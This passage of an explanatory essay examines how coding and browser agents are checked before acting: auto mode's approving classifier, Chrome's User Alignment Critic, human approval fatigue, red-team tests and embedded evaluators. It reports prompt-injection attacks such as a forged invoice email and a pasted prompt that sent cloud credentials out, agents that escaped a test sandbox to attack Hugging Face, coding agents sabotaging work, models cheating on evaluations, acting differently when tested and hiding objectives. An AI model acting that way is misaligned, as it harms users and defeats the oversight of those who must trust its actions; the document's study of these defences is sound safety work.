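*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines how far vague requests are to blame. The researchers ran Ji's 128 tasks on Claude Code and two rivals, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, each of which has its own approving model. The tasks included cancelling jobs on a shared cluster and deleting old files, and the benchmark defined which targets were in scope. Often only targets belonging to the user were in scope, although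 the request didn't mention ownership.

The approving models let through 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 78 of 84 in Codex and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code. Claude Code's classifier blocked 46 percent of the out-of-scope actions and 37 percent of the authorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The classifier had little relevant information, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three agents broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output.

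The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating for example that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to Alex and to a certain project. They submitted the same actions again. Claude Code's misses fell from 16 of 24 to 2, and its false blocks from 42 to 2 percent. (The baseline was 16 and not 13 because the verdicts varied. Across three runs on the same 24 actions with the original requests, the classifier missed 13, 10 and 16.)

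The added sentence helped the agents even more than the approvers. When the agents had it from the start, they proposed no out-of-scope action in 384 runs, and the share of tasks that Claude Code left in the correct final state rose from 25 to 94 percent. Much of the classifier's apparent bad judgement is therefore due to missing information. The design is still partly at fault, because a model that replaces the user has only what the user typed, while a user who reads "delete these files" may remember that some belong to a colleague. The experiment also took perfect statements of scope from the answer key, whereas real users would have to write their own.

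Using a stronger model left the number of misses about the same in Qwen Code and slightly raised it in Codex. In Claude Code, replacing Sonnet 5 with Claude Opus 5.5 cut misses from 10 to 1, but only because Opus refused to answer every second-stage question and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

Codex made a related mistake even when the scope was explicit, approving actions the user hadn't authorised because they seemed unlikely to do much harm. Its approving model rates each action for how well the user authorised it and how risky it is. In one run, the model correctly rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation, and rated them medium for risk, but still approved 16 of them. For nearly all of the 16, its stated reasons mentioned that the action was small or reversible.

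### When one agent hands work to another

Claude Code can start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of a job. In a subagent's conversation, the main agent's instructions appear where the user's messages would normally be, so a classifier that read only that conversation would mistake them for the user's. For example, if a user asks for a failing test to pass and the main agent tells a subagent to delete and rebuild the test database, the classifier would treat the deletion as the user's explicit request.

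The classifier therefore reviews the task and can refuse it before the subagent starts, while the record still shows that the main agent wrote it. Each of the subagent's actions then goes through the same checks as the main agent's.

A third check happens when the subagent finishes, because a page or file it read may have hijacked it. The classifier reviews the subagent's actions and final report. If it finds a problem, the report still goes to the main agent, with a warning at the top. If the classifier is unavailable, the report goes through with a note advising the main agent to verify the work. This check is much weaker than the first, since the main agent reads the suspect text either way. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a related danger, that an agent may trust a subagent's report more than a raw web page because the report came from within its own system.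 In terms of Xu and colleagues' memory ranks, the report should rank no higher than the least trusted source the subagent read.

### Back to the user after repeated blocks

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. In most sessions the reason is now just the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Auto mode resumes once the user approves one.

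At the March rate of 0.4 percent, false alarms alone would take about 5,000 harmless reviewed calls to produce 20 blocks, so most users should rarely see this fallback. An agent that keeps pursuing a dangerous goal should reach it quickly, but it may succeed first. If each of three attempts had an independent 17 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43 percent

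The attempts aren't independent, as with FlowSeal's retries, but the calculation shows that limiting them to three can't make up for a high miss rate.

The fallback also requires someone to be present. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. A false alarm therefore no longer ends an overnight job, but an agent with a bad plan can keep proposing actions with only the classifier to stop it.

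### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google's Chrome browser has an approver that works with even less information. Its agent, built on Google's Gemini models, can shop and fill in forms on websites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that compares each action the agent proposes with the user's goal and approves or rejects it. The Critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so that a web page can't influence it directly. When it rejects an action, it gives the planning model feedback for a new plan. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes the same restriction in August 2026.

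Some actions need more than the Critic's approval. Ordinary code makes the agent ask the user before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records, and the user must also confirm before Chrome signs in with a saved password. Before making a purchase or sending a message, the agent is supposed to ask permission or let the user finish the step. In auto mode, by contrast, the classifier's approval is usually final.

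Before the agent opens a site that isn't yet part of the task, a variant of the Critic also judges whether the site is relevant. If it approves the site, more pages can influence the agent. A web address can itself leak private data, so ordinary code accepts an address written by the model only if it is a known public one.

Parker calls the Critic a "high-trust system component". Evidence that it deserves that trust would have to include how often it misses harmful actions, and neither Parker nor Berschadski reports this. The comparison with auto mode can therefore cover only the designs.

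### What hiding the text costs

Both designs protect the approver by keeping untrusted text away from it, but that text may still have shaped the action it judges. Suppose Alex asks a browser agent to pay Chen's latest invoice, and a forged email in the inbox gives a new account number. The agent proposes paying Chen the right amount, using that account number. The action matches Alex's goal, and an approver that never read the email can't tell whether the number came from Chen or the forger. In Chrome the agent should ask Alex to confirm the payment, but Alex may not recognise a wrong account number either.

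Neither design meets the standard of robust declassification or its counterpart for endorsement, because the email determined where the money went. Hiding the text works well when an action looks wrong by itself, such as sending passwords to an unknown site, but is much less effective when the harm depends on where one value came from.

The filter also doesn't keep out all untrusted text. Auto mode's classifier reads whole shell commands, and an agent may have copied part of a command from a web page. Fides can limit what reaches its planner to a yes or a no, whereas a shell command can be any length. The metadata that Chrome's Critic receives should leave less room for untrusted text, but it also gives the Critic less information for judging actions.

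Anthropic openly accepts the loss of provenance. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Yang and colleagues tested nine models with and without the tool results, using the same checking procedure. When the requests were vague, the results made little difference overall, with the models missing 58 percent of out-of-scope actions without them and 62 percent with them. When the requests stated the scope, adding the results reduced misses from 9 to 2 percent. The improvement was largest for cancelled jobs, where misses fell from 60 to 4 percent, because the command contained only a job number and the owner's name appeared in an earlier result.

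The checker therefore needs both kinds of missing information. To apply a rule that only Alex's jobs may be removed, it has to know the rule and see who owns each job. The experiment measured how much the checker gains from reading tool results, but not how much an attacker would gain, because the tool results in this comparison contained no text aimed at the checker.

One compromise is for ordinary code to look up the relevant fact and pass only that to the classifier. Claude Code already does this when it checks for unsaved work. Developers can also attach notes to a tool's result for the classifier to read, which could name the owner of job abc123 or mark an account number as coming from a stranger's email. Fides's labels already hold this kind of information about a value's source. However, someone has to foresee which facts will matter, and the code must not copy a field that a stranger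 can fill with free text.

Both approvers also check actions against what the user asked for, which fails if the user's request is itself the attack. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every call it was shown when the user's own message contained the instruction to make the call. In February 2026, shortly before auto mode came out, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction, among routine setup steps, to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that a check based on the user's intent has nothing unusual to detect in such a case, and that only limits on the files and network addresses an agent can reach would have stopped the attack. Auto mode's newer ban on sending out secrets,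 which no user message can lift, also covers this attack, provided that the classifier recognises that the command would send out secrets.

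## Human reviewers who approve almost everything

After auto mode's classifier blocks an agent three times in a row, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Fides can also send a blocked call to a person. In both systems that person is an exempt component, because the software carries out whatever they approve and cannot check whether they were right to approve it.

A single click can both endorse a request and declassify data. Suppose a forged email asks for the quarterly figures, and the assistant drafts a reply that contains them. By approving the reply, Alex endorses the stranger's request and declassifies the figures to that stranger. The software would record the same "yes" even if Alex hadn't read the prompt.

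*Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024), an early study, found that people release too much private information even when they read what they are approving. Participants compared an agent's replies with replies they had written themselves. Nearly half preferred the agent's reply or thought both equally good, although the agent's reply revealed more private information. If they had sent the replies they preferred, leakage would have risen from 15.7 percent to 38.4 percent, or to 55.0 percent if "both are good" counts as approval of the agent's reply.

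### One dangerous command each

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of how well people review an agent's commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

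The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). The testers also got worse over a session, blocking about 17 percent early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Fatigue probably explains some of the decline. But Anthropic's article doesn't state that the dangerous command appeared at a random point, and testers who click quickly see more prompts, so those who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Even fresh testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't explain most of the approvals.

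Anthropic sells the classifier, commissioned the study and published it while announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, and some may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. But they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. The choice of commands probably favoured the classifier, which does much worse when the danger depends on what a vague request meant, so a test built on such requests might show a much smaller gap. For clearly dangerous commands, the testers' rate would have to be more than six times higher to match the classifier's.

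### What a second checker adds

Using both checkers seems natural. Anthropic reports that the testers blocked only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, which is enough to work out the other combinations.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either checker can stop a command, the two together stop

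(937 + 6) / 1,053 ≈ 89.6 percent

compared with 89.0 percent for the classifier alone. If the two made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught 13.6 percent of the 116 commands that the classifier missed:

116 × 143 / 1,053 ≈ 16

Testers caught 6. They blocked 14.6 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2 percent of those it allowed. The most likely reason is that some commands look harmless to both people and models. A shortfall this large would rarely happen by chance, although the evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands.

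The pair would not have done much better if the testers' blocks had been independent of the classifier's. The testers would have caught 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, instead of 6, and the pair would have reached 90.5 percent. To add much more, the testers would have had to concentrate their blocks on those 116 commands. They made 143 blocks, which would have been enough to cover all 116 and bring the pair to 100 percent.

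How the classifier and the person are combined matters more. If the classifier's block only prompts the person, who can override it, a command stays blocked only when both object. That happened in 137 cases, or 13.0 percent. This is slightly worse than having no classifier, because the person never sees the 6 commands that the classifier let through. Auto mode carries a version of this risk because it returns to manual prompts after repeated blocks, which gives the decision to the weaker checker just when the agent has been proposing actions that the classifier refused.

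The 13.0 percent figure is based on the assumption that a warning doesn't make people more careful, which is too pessimistic. In *Coding With "Enemy"*, an independent study of over 100 developers, 94 percent failed to notice that their coding agent was sabotaging the work. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, that was 83 of 88 sessions without a monitor. In 16 other sessions, a monitor displayed a correct warning, and 9 of the developers accepted the code anyway. The warning seems to have helped, but if a system lets people dismiss such warnings, much of what its monitor catches will still get through.

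### Approval rates in real use

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but that rate alone is little evidence of how carefully they read them. If three requests in a hundred deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent. To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, someone has to plant requests whose right answer is known, as Anthropic did with its testers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output for this purpose. It also suggests watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same.

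Users' settings are more revealing. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets shell commands run without an approval prompt. Nearly all of these rules allowed either any command or any program in a language such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all approval prompts switched off.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study by university researchers, drew on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. In the survey, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent.

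*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 percent. Reading the finished code doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

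Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Seventy percent of them often did so for some type of action, compared with 43 percent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

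Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm from actions the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

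The way sessions entered this comparison could explain the difference. Suppose each mode produced ten seriously harmful sessions. In manual mode, the safety systems flag those ten and 150 others, so the rate is 10 in 160, or 6.3 percent. In auto mode, they also flag many sessions in which the classifier stopped a dangerous attempt before it did any damage. If that brings the total to 420 flagged sessions, the rate is 2.4 percent, although the amount of harm is the same. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic published only percentages, so outsiders can't rule out this explanation.

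Users also chose their own mode, and those who follow Anthropic's advice to keep human review for high-stakes infrastructure have more to damage. Longer sessions could instead make auto mode look worse, since an agent that runs for hours has more time to cause harm. Some of the harm under "manual approval" may also have come from commands that a user's broad rule allowed without a prompt. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence against human judgement than the experiment with planted commands.

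### Reviewers who did better

Reviewers caught more in an independent experiment than in Anthropic's. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching actions, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

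Several differences favoured Yan's participants. Their prompts described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. They made only 18 decisions, which took 142 seconds on average, so they had little time to get tired. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, whereas Anthropic's testers looked for a single bad command among dozens of ordinary ones.

The two studies also counted different things as failures. In Yan's, 88 percent of participants allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome, but only 21 percent allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling. So people distinguished between actions when they could understand the consequences. Since the money and messages weren't real, the experiment can't show that people would do this equally well in daily life.

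Results for reviewers of finished code fell between these. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks didn't reveal. In the first round, participants fixed 10 of 36 such defects. After seeing their results, they fixed 18 of 35. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

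Participants were usually confident even when they failed, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. A visible failure seemed to make them more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with an obvious error, but only 1 of 11 when a task without errors came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest why an agent that usually works well is hard to supervise.

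### Fewer prompts

The usual remedy for approval fatigue is to ask less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, gives the argument a mathematical form. In Turan's simulation, a reviewer who can handle *C* requests before tiring judges request number *n* correctly with probability

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With *C* = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests, but is right 80 percent of the time by the 35th and only 20 percent of the time from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this model to 125 agent actions. When the system sent every action to the reviewer, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64 percent of actions, 42 percent of the dangerous ones got through, because the reviewer was less tired when they arrived.

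An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, an attack with 50 harmless actions had a 40 percent chance of success against a system that requested human approval for nearly everything. The same attack never succeeded when the system requested approval for only a quarter of the routine actions.

Turan presents this as a model that needs testing on people. The model assumes a reviewer who is perfect at the start, but Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the beginning. If inattention comes from habit or indifference rather than fatigue, showing reviewers fewer prompts will help less than the model predicts.

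Yan's experiment is the more direct test, and it found no benefit from reducing the number of prompts. In one group, a language model approved some actions itself, which cut the prompts from 18 to 10. It happened to send all seven unwanted actions to the participant, which a filter in daily use might not do. These participants blocked 53.9 percent of the unwanted actions, compared with 59.6 percent for those who saw every prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't show what would happen over a working day.

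Yan had a third group set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules also reduced the prompts, to about 11 per person, but this group did worst, blocking only 97 of 245 unwanted actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. They then approved 67 percent of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent among people who saw every prompt.

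It is unclear why they approved more, because the groups differed in several ways and the third group saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask". But some of the lost protection was avoidable. Every private-data action in the simulated day was unwanted, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything useful, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

### Prompts that show the consequence

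Many prompts give reviewers little information about the action they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't give them enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves everything in the script.

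Microsoft's sample policy for Teams produces a more useful prompt, which lists the people who would gain access to a message. Ordinary code compiles the list from the labels and the channel's membership, so the agent can't slant it. An explanation written by the agent would be less reliable, because plausible cover stories were one reason the developers in *Coding With "Enemy"* missed the sabotage.

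The sample inserts user IDs, which are long strings of letters and digits. A product would have to turn them into names before Alex could notice Marco's. Microsoft argues that such prompts would be more effective but does not report testing them on users.

Other evidence for informative prompts is indirect. Yan's plain-language descriptions may explain why those participants did well, but every group saw the same descriptions, so the experiment can't isolate their effect. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests to read secrets, but they may simply be more careful people. A proper test would show two groups the same actions and tell only one group who would gain access.

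In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2 percent of respondents were less likely to let an agent delete files. The researchers recommend that prompts also show whether the user can undo an action. Without that information, a reviewer can't easily tell whether a deletion is permanent or could be reversed with version control.

### Plans instead of commands

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. People evidently pay more attention to plans, which are in ordinary language, arrive less often, and describe something the user has an opinion about.

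Users may reject a safe plan because it solves the problem in an ugly way, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how often they catch danger. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened in an agent's work, 65 percent named a misunderstood task, 54 percent a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34 percent a risky or destructive command. Nobody has reported an experiment in which researchers plant a dangerous step in a plan and count how many people notice it.

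Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. That preference doesn't show whether they catch more problems that way. Reviewing an agent's approach has one practical benefit, because an agent that is refused a single command may try another way to the same result. Salerno and colleagues want tools that let users reject the whole approach instead.

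Approving a plan also exempts more than approving a command, because the user accepts many actions at once, often before the agent has read the untrusted text that might change what it does. The approval limits the agent only if code enforces the plan, as in SPA. Even then, a plan to "delete old branches" does not specify which branches the agent will delete or whether any belong to a colleague, so the user still needs a prompt that lists the branches.

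## How the exempt component itself is verified

Someone has to decide that the person, classifier or policy-file rule approving an agent's next step can be trusted with that power. Adding levels of review doesn't remove the need for this trust, because nobody checks the top level. For example, a company that worries its approving model is too lenient might have another model audit a sample of the verdicts, but it would then rely on the auditing model without a check. If it hired people to review the audits, it would rely on those people in the same way.

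Clark and Wilson's 1987 bookkeeping model had this problem, since the computer could enforce the list of certified procedures but couldn't check whether the certifiers had been careful. Mathematical proofs have it too. In APPA, the design in which operators register every exception in advance, Kravchenko and colleagues prove safety properties that hold whatever the agent's model does, but they count the registered approvers and sanitizers as part of the trusted computing base. One of their theorems concerns data that arrives without a label and later gets one from a registered program called a cast. Any check that passes this way would also have passed with complete labels, provided that every cast returns a label at least as strict as the correct one. The proof assumes that casts meet this condition, even when a classifier does the casting.

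A designer can reasonably end the chain of verification at code small enough to prove correct, at a power so narrow that misuse would do little harm, or at evidence from parties who don't depend on one another.

### Where the regress can stop

Proof works for the code that joins labels, because a programmer can specify exactly what it should do. The program that checks the proof must also be trusted, but it can be small, and people who use it for unrelated proofs also have reason to find its bugs. A language model's judgments can't be proved correct this way, because nobody has a formal definition of "this message hints at Mark's diagnosis" to prove them against. Proof can still cover the code around the model, for instance by showing that every message goes to the model for checking and that a blocked message never leaves the system.

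A narrow exemption does work for a language model, even a badly misaligned one. Imagine a shop that lets a model approve refunds of up to $20, with ordinary code that stops it after 200 refunds a day. If every decision is wrong, the shop loses

200 × $20 = $4,000

a day. The shop doesn't need to know the model's error rate to work this out. It needs to trust only the limit and the counter, which a programmer can test. APPA applies the same idea to casts by giving each one a ceiling. If the ceiling is "suspicious", a classifier that an attacker has fooled still can't mark a web page as trusted.

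Many jobs can't be narrowed this way. One sentence can reveal a diagnosis, and one shell command can delete a database, so limiting the number of approvals does little good. Designs such as FlowSeal and auto mode must therefore rely largely on evidence that the model judges well. Evidence from outsiders helps in practice, because a false conclusion then survives only if separate parties make compatible mistakes. How much it helps depends on how independent the parties are and what they measured. It doesn't logically end the regress, since each outsider's competence is also an assumption.

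### What the tests of auto mode establish

Auto mode's classifier, the Claude model that approves a coding agent's actions, has had more published testing than most exempt components. Anthropic gave Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, two weeks to attack it. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo retested it with attacks Anthropic had never seen.

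On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. Over the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. That combined figure is slightly flattering, because it includes attacks Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. If the old version missed 12 of every 100 unseen attacks, the new one would miss about

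0.5 × 12 + 0.02 × 88 ≈ 7.8

so most of the improvement seems to carry over. The new misses are a warning, though. A test result belongs to one version of a classifier, and an update can reopen a gap that an earlier version had closed.

Anthropic also commissioned a test from another company, Trajectory Labs, which planted malicious instructions in material that agents would read. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times and did not show them to Anthropic beforehand. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

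A score of zero is compatible with a rate above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the *n* attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With *n* = 720, the bound is 0.4 percent. But the ten runs of each scenario share the same task and planted text, so a model that resists once will probably resist again. If the ten runs always agreed, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and the bound would be 4.1 percent. The right bound probably lies between these two figures, though even 72 overstates the number of independent results if the scenarios resemble one another.

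A larger problem is that the zero is weak evidence about the classifier, because the agents resisted nearly every attack without it. With auto mode switched off, the attacks succeeded in 0.09 percent of attempts on average. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce about 0.65 successes, so an agent with no classifier would have roughly an even chance of scoring zero. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would tune them against the model in use.

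The same test is more informative about OpenAI's approver, because many attacks got past the agent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent of the time in Codex's Auto-review mode. The approver apparently stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that got past the agent.

For real mistakes by an overeager agent, the best evidence is still Anthropic's set of 52 cases, which gives an interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent for the miss rate. Narrowing this to 3 points either side would take about 600 cases. Anthropic explains that the set is small because, for each case, Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent attempts without a miss.

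All of these figures also depend on who decides what counts as a failure. For example, audits of AI agents on hacking exercises have reported very different rates of cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3 percent of the logs from one benchmark. In Kouremetis's own audit of 1,518 runs by 22 models, 37.1 percent of the passes under ordinary instructions involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The audits used different denominators and covered different runs, but the gap is so large that some auditors likely missed a lot of cheating.

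One remedy is to remove the judge from the test. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable cheats into coding tasks, so that ordinary code can check whether an agent has used one. This stops the regress for that test, but it misses any cheat that the designer didn't build in.

### Models that behave differently when tested

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which cases the tester drew. It also assumes that the component will treat real cases the way it treated the test cases. That assumption fails if the component can recognise a test, and testing more cases does not fix this.

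If a classifier would approve 10 percent of real attacks, but recognises 95 percent of tests as tests and makes no mistakes on them, its measured miss rate would be about 0.5 percent. It would have about a 70 percent chance of passing 72 tests without a miss, and the tester would then report an upper bound of 4.1 percent, less than half the true rate. If the classifier recognised every test, no number of tests would be enough to detect its misses on real attacks.

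There is evidence for this concern in language models generally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behaviour. Even without any intent to deceive, a classifier might be more careful with test cases because they resemble its training examples.

Anthropic's published results contain no sign of this in auto mode's classifier, but neither outside test was designed to detect it. It is somewhat less likely because Apollo placed its attacks inside real sessions, and because the classifier's stripped-down input leaves less room than a full transcript for clues that a test is under way. Planting known dangerous actions in live traffic and intercepting them before they run would leave even fewer clues.

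### Looking inside the model

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could in principle reveal a bad aim that the model never displays in tests. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes an encouraging experiment. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring models used in its training, and to hide that aim. They then asked four teams to look for concerning behaviour without telling them what it was. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the hidden aim, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

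For an exempt component, the result is useful mainly as an argument about access. It doesn't show that a model that passes an audit is free of problems, because the researchers had planted an aim they could describe, and an aim that arises by accident may be vaguer. It is much easier to confirm a problem that somebody has found than to show that none exists, as Feng and Stiller proved for leaks.

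A developer can also read the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic treats as a complement to auto mode. The reasoning may reveal a harmful aim when the model's actions look harmless, and auto mode's classifier may still block an action if the model hides its reasoning. Both methods fail if the actions look harmless and the reasoning doesn't mention the aim.

### Evaluators inside the companies

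Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this access comes too late, because a misaligned model can do damage inside a company long before release, and covers too little, because much of the risk depends on the company's own monitors and procedures. Its main example is an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The problem arose during development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

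Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a six-person team from METR, a non-profit evaluator. The team uses company laptops and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

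Using an embedded team is a change from earlier practice. In a 2025 pilot review, the company under review supplied nearly all of METR's non-public evidence, which consisted of existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. When reviewing the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's reasons for its redactions. An embedded team can also look for documents that nobody thought to hand over.

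Publication is the weaker part. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, whereas in October it had described only narrow categories. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers which of them depended on redacted evidence. The assessment was about the pace of research, not about any monitor, but it raises the same problem, because readers can't check the redacted evidence and have to trust METR.

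OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their own controls or their successors' alignment, and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. Its agreement lets it disclose the limits it worked under, so readers can learn what it was unable to examine. Transluce's staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

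Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot is much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI started it voluntarily.

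A harsher objection applies to both companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

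The point about authority seems right to methodical readers of bank regulation, since a bank can't dismiss its examiner. But an evaluator without authority can still publish an unfavorable finding, and Anthropic has given up the right to block publication.

The arrangement therefore provides useful evidence about a company that wants to be checked, but much less about one that has something to hide.

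### Whether models go easy on themselves

An approving model often comes from the same company as the agent, so it matters whether models excuse their own conduct. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that they often do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability tests, including shortcuts that the rules explicitly banned. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates from 475 runs per model, including 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. When a user challenged the models afterwards, they called the rule-breaking wrong less than half the time, according to CyberScoop.

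A model that judges its own shortcut acceptable might well approve the same shortcut by another agent. But AISI questioned models about their own conduct after the fact, which is different from asking a fresh copy to judge a bare command. Auto mode's classifier does not receive the agent's justifications, which may make it less lenient.

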